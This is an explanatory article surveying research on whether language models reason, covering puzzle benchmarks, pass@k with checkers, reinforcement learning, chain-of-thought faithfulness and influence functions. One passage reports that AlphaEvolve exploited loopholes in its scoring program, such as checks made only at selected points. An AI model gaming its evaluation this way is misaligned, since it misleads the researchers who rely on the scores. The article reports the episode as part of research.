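|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Each question asks for only one new term and supplies the earlier ones correctly, so mistakes can't carry over from one question to the next. But each question takes more work as the number of known terms grows. With 127 known terms, about half of which are active in any example, the model has to evaluate around 2,000 terms. If it evaluated each one with 99.9% reliability, it would get them all right only 13% of the time. The collapse may therefore come from small errors building up, as in the Tower of Hanoi, but within a single step.

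The results with code also show that the models understood the task well enough to write a program for it. Because the formulas were new, this is better evidence of understanding than a textbook program for the Tower of Hanoi. It does not settle Bubeck's claim, because the task is different.

### Grid puzzles

Grid puzzles such as Sudoku leave less room for a known list of moves, since every grid needs its own chain of deductions. Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026), in *TopoBench*, collected 900 puzzles of six kinds at three levels of difficulty. In one kind, the solver draws a single closed loop around numbered cells, and in another, the solver connects islands with bridges. The models could write up to 100,000 tokens but could not run code. These are the average scores of the three best of the nine models:

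| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 71% | 44% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 35% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58% | 37% | 10% |

None of these models solved any loop puzzle above the easy level. The boards grew only from about 5 × 5 to 10 × 10 cells, but the hard puzzles also needed longer chains of deduction.

To find the cause, Maniparambil and colleagues then gave the model the beginning of a correct solution, inserted a particular kind of mistake and measured how often the model still finished the puzzle. Committing too early to a wrong path and breaking a rule each lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Repetition was very common in the reasoning text but did not measurably lower accuracy.

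In a further test on the hard bridge puzzles, a program tracked the board and gave the model the number of bridges each island still needed. Accuracy rose by about 10 points. When the program only redrew the grid as text, accuracy fell. So part of the difficulty was reading the state of the puzzle from a grid of characters, which people can usually do at a glance. A low score on these puzzles may be due as much to the format as to weak deduction.

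Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, tested 51 models on 300 puzzles of 20 kinds. GPT-5.2 solved 0.3% without reasoning and 27% at its highest reasoning setting. On a subset of 84 puzzles, its score rose from 20% to 56% when it could make moves one at a time and have a program check the board for broken rules. Length was again a poor guide to difficulty. The number of moves explained only 9% of the variation between puzzles, while the solution's compressibility, which depends on how repetitive it is, explained 39%.

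Scores on such puzzles have risen quickly. Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, gave leading language models very hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes of 30 × 30 cells. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 puzzles of either kind. In October, newer models had 50 of each:

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 26% |
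| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 12% |

Many of the remaining failures came from token limits and formatting rather than errors of logic. Claude reached its limit of 100,000 tokens on 14 of the 50 Sudoku puzzles, and only three of its answers broke a Sudoku rule. In the mazes, each model returned 16 to 18 badly formed grids, nearly always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30. But each also gave 14 to 21 paths that reached the goal but were longer than the shortest one, which is a real failure to solve the problem.

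### What a length curve measures

A graph of success rate against puzzle length mainly measures how reliably a model can carry out many steps in a row. If errors are independent, a model that completes half of its 693-move runs gets about 99.9% of moves right. Cutting its error rate to a tenth would let it complete runs ten times as long just as often, but on the Tower of Hanoi this adds only three or four discs. A graph by number of discs therefore makes large improvements look small.

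This reliability is one part of reasoning, because a single wrong step can ruin a long proof or calculation. Reasoning also includes finding a method, recognising when it no longer applies and noticing one's own mistakes. The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of whether a system can find a method, because the solution is in many textbooks.

High reliability on a long chain of deductions also doesn't imply general reasoning. Davis and colleagues built a network with only 800,000 parameters and trained it on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles. It solved 99.999% of the 422,786 puzzles in the Sudoku-Extreme test, far more than any of the language models, but the researchers had to train a separate network for the mazes.

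## Many attempts and a checker

A language model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts is of little use to someone who asks it once. With a checker that can identify the right answer, the same model has a 50% chance of solving the problem within 69 attempts and a 92% chance within 256. A high score in mathematics or programming can therefore come from a weak solver, many attempts and a good checker. Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to do in one attempt what it could already do in many.

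### The chance that one of *k* attempts is right

Researchers call this chance pass@*k*. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 1% and *k* = 256, this gives 1 − 0.99^256, or 92.4%. The figure assumes that something can identify a correct answer. A user who can't tell which of the 256 answers are right has two or three correct ones on average, but a random pick is still right only 1% of the time.

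Testers don't know *p*, so they estimate pass@*k* from a limited number of attempts. The usual estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The tester collects *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the *c* correct ones. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* of the attempts, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of these contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*). With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the simpler formula gives 49%. Estimates made this way are too low on average.

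A benchmark's pass@*k* is an average over its problems, so it depends on how a model's successes are spread across them. Suppose two models both score 10% with one attempt. The first has a 10% chance of solving each problem, while the second always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. With 256 attempts per problem, the first model reaches almost 100% and the second stays at 10%.

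### What the checker contributes

Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, on 164 programming problems. Each problem came with unit tests, which run the model's program and compare its results with the expected ones. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the unit tests to pick an attempt, but only 44.5% when they picked the one to which the model had given the highest average probability. Most of the gain from extra attempts therefore depended on using the tests to choose among them.

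Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found the same on harder tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects with tests to check each fix, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%. The competition problems in MATH have no such tests. A small Llama 3 model produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of them in 100 attempts and to 98.44% in 10,000. But when a majority vote or a second model had to pick the answer, the same increase in attempts raised the score at best from 40.50% to 41.41%.

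With many attempts, a model can also get answers right by luck. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Neither it nor any larger Pythia model solved any of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code. Guessing probably helps explain the difference too, since many MATH answers are short numbers, while a program has to pass every test.

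### What reinforcement learning adds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@*k* to test whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. They compared models before this training (base models) with the same models afterwards. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them when both had tens to hundreds of attempts. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, at different stages of training. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad problems, and MATH500 is a selection from MATH.

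| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The Omni-MATH test has 821 problems, so the drop from 69.1% to 63.9% is about 2.2 standard errors, even without comparing the results problem by problem. The changes on MATH500 with 256 attempts are small enough to be noise. Another model trained from the same base solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, while the base model solved those 19 and four more.

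Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce good solutions it could already reach, but doesn't create new ones. A model that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions (distillation) beat its base model at every number of attempts, so comparing models over many attempts can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

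The training procedure suggests a reason. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two of eight attempts are right, they get +1.73 each and the wrong ones get −0.58. But if all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing about that problem from the rewards. At a success rate of 1%, all eight attempts are wrong in 92% of groups.

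### Right answers with unsound steps

Base models may do well at large *k* partly because they guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its steps were correct. Another language model judged the steps of each solution several times.

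By this stricter measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters outperformed its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME with up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially wide on the 2025 exam, whose problems were too new to be in the base model's training data. But training made little difference on MATH-500 and another school competition, and none on a set with many physics problems.

Guessing can't be the whole explanation, though. Yue and colleagues saw the base models overtake the trained ones on programming problems too, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test. They also read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems in GSM8K and 5 of 6 on the AIME, but these samples are small. Wen and colleagues checked far more attempts, but used a language model as the judge, which may be biased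 towards a trained model's style.

### Longer training, new problems and a teacher

Yue and colleagues stopped after 450 steps, and longer training might discover more. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, cites a 2025 report by Liu and colleagues that prolonged training does expand the set of problems a model can solve. Yang then compared 20 trained models with the models they started from and divided each gain into three parts:

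- *Finishing* is answering before the token limit.
- *Reliability* is being right more often once finished.
- *Reach* is solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight of its attempts, minus the reverse.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Under tight token limits, most of the change came from finishing answers within the limit. Finishing also accounted for all of the physics gain for ProRL v2, a model from the prolonged-training line, at the token limit used in its training. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of these successes held up. All 20 models had started from models that already wrote long reasoning text, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add.

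Cai and colleagues used a teacher to address the problem of groups in which every attempt is wrong. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on the teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. So training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher, as in distillation.

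*KARL* (2026) offers evidence from training without this kind of teacher. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, a search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. That is a large gain, but sixteen attempts are too few to rule out that the base model would catch up if given more.

Some of the evidence on the other side is also weak. *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats a fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 as a sign of sharpening, but with 30 test problems, that means 19 solved instead of 20. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has a more direct test. It lists 29 school arithmetic problems that a model solved only after training, and the base model solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts.

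Overall, sharpening describes ordinary reinforcement learning on small open models well. Few of these experiments used models with more than 32 billion parameters, so they show little about the strongest models.

The difference between sharpening and new ability is also less clear in long solutions. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 98% per step, the model succeeds in 36% of attempts. The base model could already do every step, but in a test with 256 attempts it would almost certainly have failed them all, and the proof would have seemed beyond it.

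Training seems to work by changing a small number of token choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only about 4% of the tokens, yet it raised the score with one attempt from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" raised it to 13.2%. With 256 attempts, the base model with substitutions solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so a model can become more reliable without losing as much variety as the trained model did.

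### AlphaEvolve's search over programs

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) calls AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, "a sophisticated search algorithm". The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, tried it on 67 problems. Most involve finding the best object by some measure, such as the tightest packing of given shapes.

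AlphaEvolve starts with a few simple programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, a scoring program runs the new versions, and the best of these become the starting point for further changes. In the usual mode, each program is a search method that has perhaps 100 seconds to improve on the best object found so far, so one slow call to the language model can start a fast search through millions of candidates.

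The system matched the best known result on most of the problems, improved on it in several, and fell short on some. In a harder mode, it had to write one program that works for every size of a problem. It did this for Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, and found a slightly smaller construction in three dimensions for infinitely many cases. Other AI systems then proved that the construction works.

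Georgiev and colleagues also acknowledge how much people contributed. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve found only weak constructions until they told it what size was possible, after which it eventually found constructions of that size. It consistently did better when a subject expert wrote the prompt. It also exploited loopholes in the scoring, for instance when the scoring program checked a condition only at selected points. The researchers recommend AlphaEvolve for problems that can be solved with the right combination of standard ideas, and think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

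### Insight and brute force in brainteasers

A correct answer doesn't show whether a solver had an insight or tried every possibility. In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied this with 242 mathematics and 236 logic puzzles from the website Braingle. They defined brute force as a simple, exhaustive search through the possibilities, and a creative solution as one that uses an insight to avoid most of that search.

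In one puzzle, the solver has to find a six-digit number. One long clue concerns the sum of the number and its five rotations (for 416723, these are 167234, 672341 and so on). Each digit appears once in every column, so the sum is always 111,111 times the sum of the digits, here 111,111 × 23 = 2,555,553. The human solution starts with this clue, which quickly eliminates most candidates. OpenAI's o3 left it until the end, worked through a much longer list of candidates and added up the six numbers.

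All seven models found insightful solutions to many puzzles, and all sometimes used brute force where the human solution didn't. Stronger models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did this much less often than weaker ones. Prompting for rigorous mathematical reasoning also reduced brute force, and adding a hint reduced it further.

The labels came from o3, which also judged its own solutions. They describe the written solution, which can leave out failed attempts. Even so, the trend goes against the idea that stronger models solve puzzles simply by trying more possibilities.

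### Blind and guided search

People also try a number in a puzzle and cross it out, and mathematicians discard most of their ideas, so searching can be part of reasoning. We can judge a solver's skill by how few candidates it needs compared with a blind search, which tries them without judging which are more promising.

Two models that each succeed on 1% of attempts, one at an AIME problem and one at writing a program, would have the same pass@256, but by this standard their results can mean very different things. On the AIME problem, 1% is only ten times better than picking a number from 0 to 999 at random. A program of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^235 possible combinations. Even if 10^100 of them worked, a random one would be right once in 10^135 attempts. Choosing among 256 candidates can narrow the possibilities by a factor of 256 at most, so a model that writes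 a working program once in a hundred attempts has done almost all the narrowing before the checker runs.

The number of candidates also shows how much the language model guides AlphaEvolve's search. FunSearch, its predecessor, used millions of outputs from small models, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands from stronger ones, though the two systems also differ in other ways. In a direct comparison on one problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one.

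A small number of candidates rules out blind search but not retrieval. A model that has memorised the program will get it right the first time, so testers still need variants or new problems.

It also matters whether the model or a set of unit tests does the checking. A model that rejects a bad idea in its own reasoning text can do the same on a problem that has no tests. But if unit tests reject the idea, the success shows what the model and the tests can do together. We should not expect the DeepSeek model to match its 56% on bug reports when it works in a project without tests.

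### What a report should disclose

To interpret a score from repeated attempts, a reader needs to know:

- how many attempts the system had per problem, and whether it got feedback between them
- what chose the final answer, and whether it had access to the correct answer or the hidden tests
- how many tokens and how much money the system used, including on failures
- which problems it tried without success, and what hints people gave it

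Waugh does much of this for the grid puzzles. When models could make moves and have the board checked, a typical attempt took 29 turns and 17 minutes, and the longest took 1,221 turns and more than 14 hours. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting cost $9.74 per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning solved 0.3% of the puzzles in a single response and 30% of a smaller set with the checker. Reporting a score without saying whether the model had the checker would therefore be very misleading.

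To interpret a score, readers need to know the cost as well as the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues gave the DeepSeek model five attempts at each bug report and GPT-4o one. DeepSeek fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, and GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39. Cost matters just as much for o3's high-compute result on the ARC puzzles. When a system proves an open conjecture, the number of attempts and the cost both help predict how likely it is to prove the next one.

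## Whether the written reasoning and the training documents explain the answer

A right answer can come from reasoning or from retrieval, so some researchers have looked for evidence of which one produced it in the model's written reasoning, its training documents and its internal activity. They have found that the written reasoning is often a poor record of how a model reached its answer, but this doesn't show that the model did no reasoning.

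For the farmer's puzzle, a model might write out the usual solution, which starts by supposing that every animal is a chicken. Internally, it might have halved the 94 legs and subtracted the 35 heads, which also gives 12 rabbits. The text would then describe a method the model didn't use, but the one it did use would still be sound. People's accounts of their own thinking can be unreliable in the same way.

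### Maze solvers trained on the wrong searches

Reasoning text in ordinary language is hard to check, so Kambhampati's group turned to mazes, where a program can check every written step. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 × 30 cells. The researchers solved each maze with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and picks the one with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps to the goal.

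The researchers recorded these searches and trained one model to write out the search and then the path. Another model learned from the same mazes and the same correct paths, but each search came from a different maze. For comparison, they also trained a model on the paths alone. These are the shares of new mazes that each model solved:

| Test mazes | Paths only | Correct searches | Searches from other mazes |
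|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Many short dead ends | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The model trained on mismatched searches never wrote a valid search for the maze it had to solve, yet it did about as well as the model trained on correct searches, or better. Writing out a correct search therefore can't explain its large advantage over the model trained on paths alone.

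Even a model trained on correct searches could write an invalid one and then give a correct path. This was rare on familiar mazes, but in a separate test with mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, 48% of the correct paths came after an invalid search. Reinforcement learning didn't reliably help. In one model, it raised the share of solved mazes from 56% to 89%, while the share of those solutions that came with a valid search fell from 81% to 43%. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine he doubts this kind of training encourages models to write faithful reasoning text.

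These models were trained only on mazes, and the result looks different in a model with ordinary training. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 50,000 mazes. It solved 99.7% of familiar mazes after training on paths alone and 98.0% after training on mismatched searches, so the irrelevant text brought no benefit. On mazes with long corridors, it scored 99.3% after training on correct searches, 78.2% after paths alone, and 76.6% after mismatched searches. But on caves, paths alone worked best. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with their main findings, but they suggest that the content of the text can matter once a model has learned ordinary language.

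### Dots in place of steps

Irrelevant text might help a small model by letting it do more calculations. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row. Extra tokens let it run more calculations in parallel, whatever the tokens are.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that even text with no content can help a model answer correctly. Their 34-million-parameter model received a list of numbers, such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, and had to decide whether any three of them have digits that add up to a number ending in 0 in every column. Here the answer is yes, because 75, 22 and 13 give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. On lists of twelve three-digit numbers, models that answered immediately scored 66%, close to guessing, while models that first received a row of dots scored 100%.

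The dots worked only after special training. Half of the training examples contained written steps that added each pair of numbers separately, so that no step depended on another. Without these examples, accuracy stayed at about 71%. When later steps in the examples used earlier results, the model failed to learn the skill in eight of nine runs. Dots also can't replace reasoning text on every problem, because a model can start its next calculation from a written intermediate result but not from a dot.

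Large models of 2023, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with dots than without, but newer ones gain a little. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots raised the score of the open model DeepSeek V3 from 21.1% to 24.1% on a task called 2-fact addition. Counting to 50 raised the score of Kimi K2, another open model, from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler helped only when it came after the question, which fits the idea that the models use it to work on the problem.

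When a model writes out ordinary reasoning, its answer seems to depend mostly on the intermediate results in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that, on tasks such as long multiplication, deleting everything except numbers and symbols from the reasoning text made little difference. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes more generally that the text stores the current state of a calculation, and that its meaning in English may be misleading. If so, a model could depend heavily on text that a human reader misunderstands.

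### Changing and deleting steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each written step affects the answer. They tested only open models, with between 1.5 billion and about a trillion parameters, mostly on mathematics problems. They changed the numbers in a step by up to 3, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how far the probability of its original answer moved. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

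score = ½(|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

If altering a step lowers the probability from 98.0% to 97.6% in the intact text and from 40.0% to 39.8% in the altered text, the step's score is the average of 0.004 and 0.002, or 0.003. Zhao and colleagues call steps with a score of 0.005 or less decorative. On the MATH problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% of those by Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron 3 Super. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps barely reduced its accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps reduced it quickly.

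A useful step can still get a low score. The model has to answer immediately after the step, so an early step may have no measurable effect because the answer is still a long way off. Setting up the right equation, for instance, could score low even if everything that follows depends on it. This may be one reason why later steps tended to score higher. The deletion test has a similar weakness. The researchers deleted steps from finished solutions, but a step that can be deleted from a finished solution may still have been needed to find it, just as a mathematician may need false starts to find a proof.

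A further experiment avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened solutions and then had it solve new problems by itself. It kept its accuracy of 88% on MATH while writing 488 tokens on average instead of 732. So at least a third of its text was unnecessary. (Zhao and colleagues give the reduction as 66%, but that is roughly the share that remained.)

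Some of the checking in reasoning text also seems to have no effect on the answer. When Zhao and colleagues put errors into the earlier steps but left a later, correct check in place, models sometimes gave a wrong answer despite the check. The researchers then compared the internal activity for high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added the difference to the activity for the unused checks. At best, this corrected about half of the wrong answers. Whether a model uses a step therefore depends partly on internal activity that researchers can change but that readers can't see in the text.

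### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati compares reasoning text to mumbling to jog one's memory. In his hypothesis of approximate retrieval, the text makes the model more likely to produce useful pieces of solutions it saw in training, which it then combines. Related words may help even if they don't form an argument. Training on problems with checkable answers supplies many more such pieces, which would explain why models have improved steadily in mathematics and programming.

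In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) defend a narrower claim. They accept that intermediate text improves answers, but deny that readers can assume it shows the model's thinking or leads logically to the solution. The experiments with mazes and dots support this claim better than they support approximate retrieval, because generating irrelevant text could also give a model extra steps for a real calculation.

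If the broader hypothesis is right, success should depend more on how closely a problem resembles the training examples than on how hard it is. One of the maze models fits this prediction well. It solved about 80% of familiar mazes but only 5 of 100 nearly trivial ones, in which the start and the goal lay in open space, and it often kept writing until it ran out of room. Changing a step in the written reasoning should also often fail to change the answer in the way logic requires. Suppose a tester changes "12 rabbits" to "14 rabbits" in the farmer's puzzle and asks the model to continue. A model that follows its own steps should now give 21 chickens, while one that recalls the familiar answer should still give 23.

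Reliable success on problems whose structure differs from everything in the training data would count against approximate retrieval. This is hard to establish for the strongest models, because outsiders can't inspect their training data. Whether such success counts against the hypothesis also depends on how large the retrieved pieces are. A model that retrieves whole solutions is not doing much reasoning, but combining single retrieved steps correctly on an unfamiliar problem is much of what people mean by reasoning. Without a stated size for the pieces, the hypothesis is too vague to rule out many results.

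Bubeck takes the opposite view, that OpenAI's models reason as a human would, and cites the reasoning OpenAI published for its solution to the unit distance problem in geometry. But the published text is a summary of the original reasoning, which two experts wrote with the help of another OpenAI model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their models' original reasoning text private. Readers can check whether the published argument is sound, but they can't change its steps and see whether the model's answer changes too. The summary is therefore much better evidence that the model found a valid argument than that it found the argument in a human way.

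### Tracing answers to training documents

The most direct way to test whether a document contributed to an answer is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for millions of documents would take too much computation, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the effect from a model they have already trained. They calculate which small changes to the parameters would make the document more probable and which would make the answer more probable. If the two sets of changes are largely similar, training on the document probably helped to produce the answer.

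The influence of a document *x* on an answer is −∇*f*ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*x*), where *f* is the logarithm of the answer's probability, *L*(*x*) is the model's prediction error on the document, and ∇ measures how a quantity responds to small changes in each parameter. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the total training error curves as the parameters change. The formula divides by *H* because training moves some parameters more easily than others. For models with billions of parameters, *H* is so large that researchers have to approximate it.

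Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each of its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points.

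For the factual questions, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematics problems, this happened only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Ruis and colleagues found that the sample did contain answers to intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 two-step sums, but the documents containing them did not rank among the top 500.

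The documents that influenced the models' answers to mathematics questions often showed how to solve the same type of problem. For the larger model, the 100 most influential documents for every slope question included at least one with the formula (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁), written as mathematics or as computer code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the others, while a document that influenced one factual answer usually had little influence on another. The models also relied less on any single document for mathematics than for facts.

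This is good evidence that the models did not look up stored answers to these problems. It is weaker evidence against retrieval in a wider sense that includes recalling the pattern of an answer. A model that has learned the slope formula from many documents and puts in new numbers is applying a procedure, but it didn't have to find that procedure itself. Kambhampati could accept all of these results and keep his hypothesis. They would be stronger evidence against it if the models had combined procedures from different fields to solve an unfamiliar problem.

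Ruis and colleagues examined only a small part of the training data and left out the later fine-tuning stage, so they might have missed rare but decisive documents. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and they don't claim that models never retrieve answers to reasoning problems.

### Checking influence by retraining

Influence scores are estimates, and two studies from November 2026 tested such estimates by retraining small models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models with and without the sentences that support a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. The method identified the sentences supporting some grammatical patterns well, but did poorly on facts. At most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both things a fact connects, such as Paris and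 France, and many of the others mentioned only one.

An influence function can miss documents that contain an answer, so their absence from a list of 500 is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison between facts and mathematics is more reliable, because Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both. They had also tested the method by removing influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining, which lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of documents at random.

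In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested a different method, which traces influence back through the actual steps of training. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on web text and artificial arithmetic. Over a full training run of the smaller model, the estimates barely predicted what happened when they removed data and retrained, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.22. Over short stretches of training, correlations were often above 0.9. But a ranking of individual passages from one run was almost useless for another run with a different random start, and only the patterns for whole types of material were stable. Conclusions about what kinds of documents support reasoning therefore look safer than claims about any particular document.

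### Partial rules inside the model

If a model can work out an answer before it writes the steps, those steps can't be how it found the answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), using three open models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They cut off the reasoning text at different points and made the model answer. The problems were school arithmetic from GSM8K and competition problems from the AIME, each in eleven languages.

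On school problems in widely used languages, the largest model gave the right answer about 20% of the time with no reasoning text. Liu and colleagues calculated a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model gives correct answers before the result appears in its reasoning text. In English, this model scored 0.53 on the school problems but only 0.06 on the AIME. The written steps may therefore be partly redundant on easy problems and still be necessary on hard ones, so findings about decorative steps on easy problems can't be extended to long proofs.

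Liu and colleagues found signs that the models had memorised some of the problems, but concluded that memorisation didn't explain all the early answers. The language of the problem also mattered. The same model scored only 0.30 on the school problems in Swahili, although the arithmetic was identical. To see how answers form, the researchers applied the model's final output step to its earlier layers, which roughly shows what it would have answered if it had stopped there. The answers developed similarly across languages, and followed the English pattern most closely in languages with plenty of training text. The models seem to have a way of solving the problems that is shared across languages but works less well when the wording is less familiar.

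The arithmetic models of Lee and colleagues provide a clearer test because the researchers controlled all the training data. Their training data included single operations and problems that multiply and then add, but no problems that add and then multiply. The test had 200 problems in the missing order, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the sum by 3 to get 156. The larger model solved all 200, while models trained without arithmetic solved none.

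When the researchers removed the worked examples partway through training, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of random material. The examples had the same format as the test, so they may have taught the model how to lay out its answer as well as how to combine operations. The model had learned only part of a general rule. It could put familiar operations in a new order, which it couldn't have done just by storing complete solutions, but its arithmetic was accurate only for numbers within the range covered in training.

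## Coloured-grid puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

In 2019, François Chollet published a set of coloured-grid puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to test whether a machine can learn a new rule from a few examples. Language models solved almost none of them until 2024. By November 2026, the best models solved 98.5% of them and almost 96% of a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. Chollet wanted the puzzles to be impossible to prepare for, but developers can now train models on huge numbers of similar ones. Small programs that can do nothing else also solve many of the puzzles. A high score is therefore good evidence of skill with grid rules but weak evidence of general reasoning.

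### A puzzle with grey cells

In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, each starting grid has three rows of three cells, with one grey cell and two black ones in each row. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change. The change fills each row with a single colour, which is red if the grey cell was on the left, yellow if it was in the middle and green if it was on the right. The solver has to work out this rule and apply it to a new grid.

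People see the grids as pictures. Language models usually receive them as text, with a digit for each colour. If 0 is black, 5 is grey, 2 is red, 3 is green and 4 is yellow, a new grid and its answer look like this:

| | New grid | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0 0 5 | 3 3 3 |
| Middle row | 5 0 0 | 2 2 2 |
| Bottom row | 0 5 0 | 4 4 4 |

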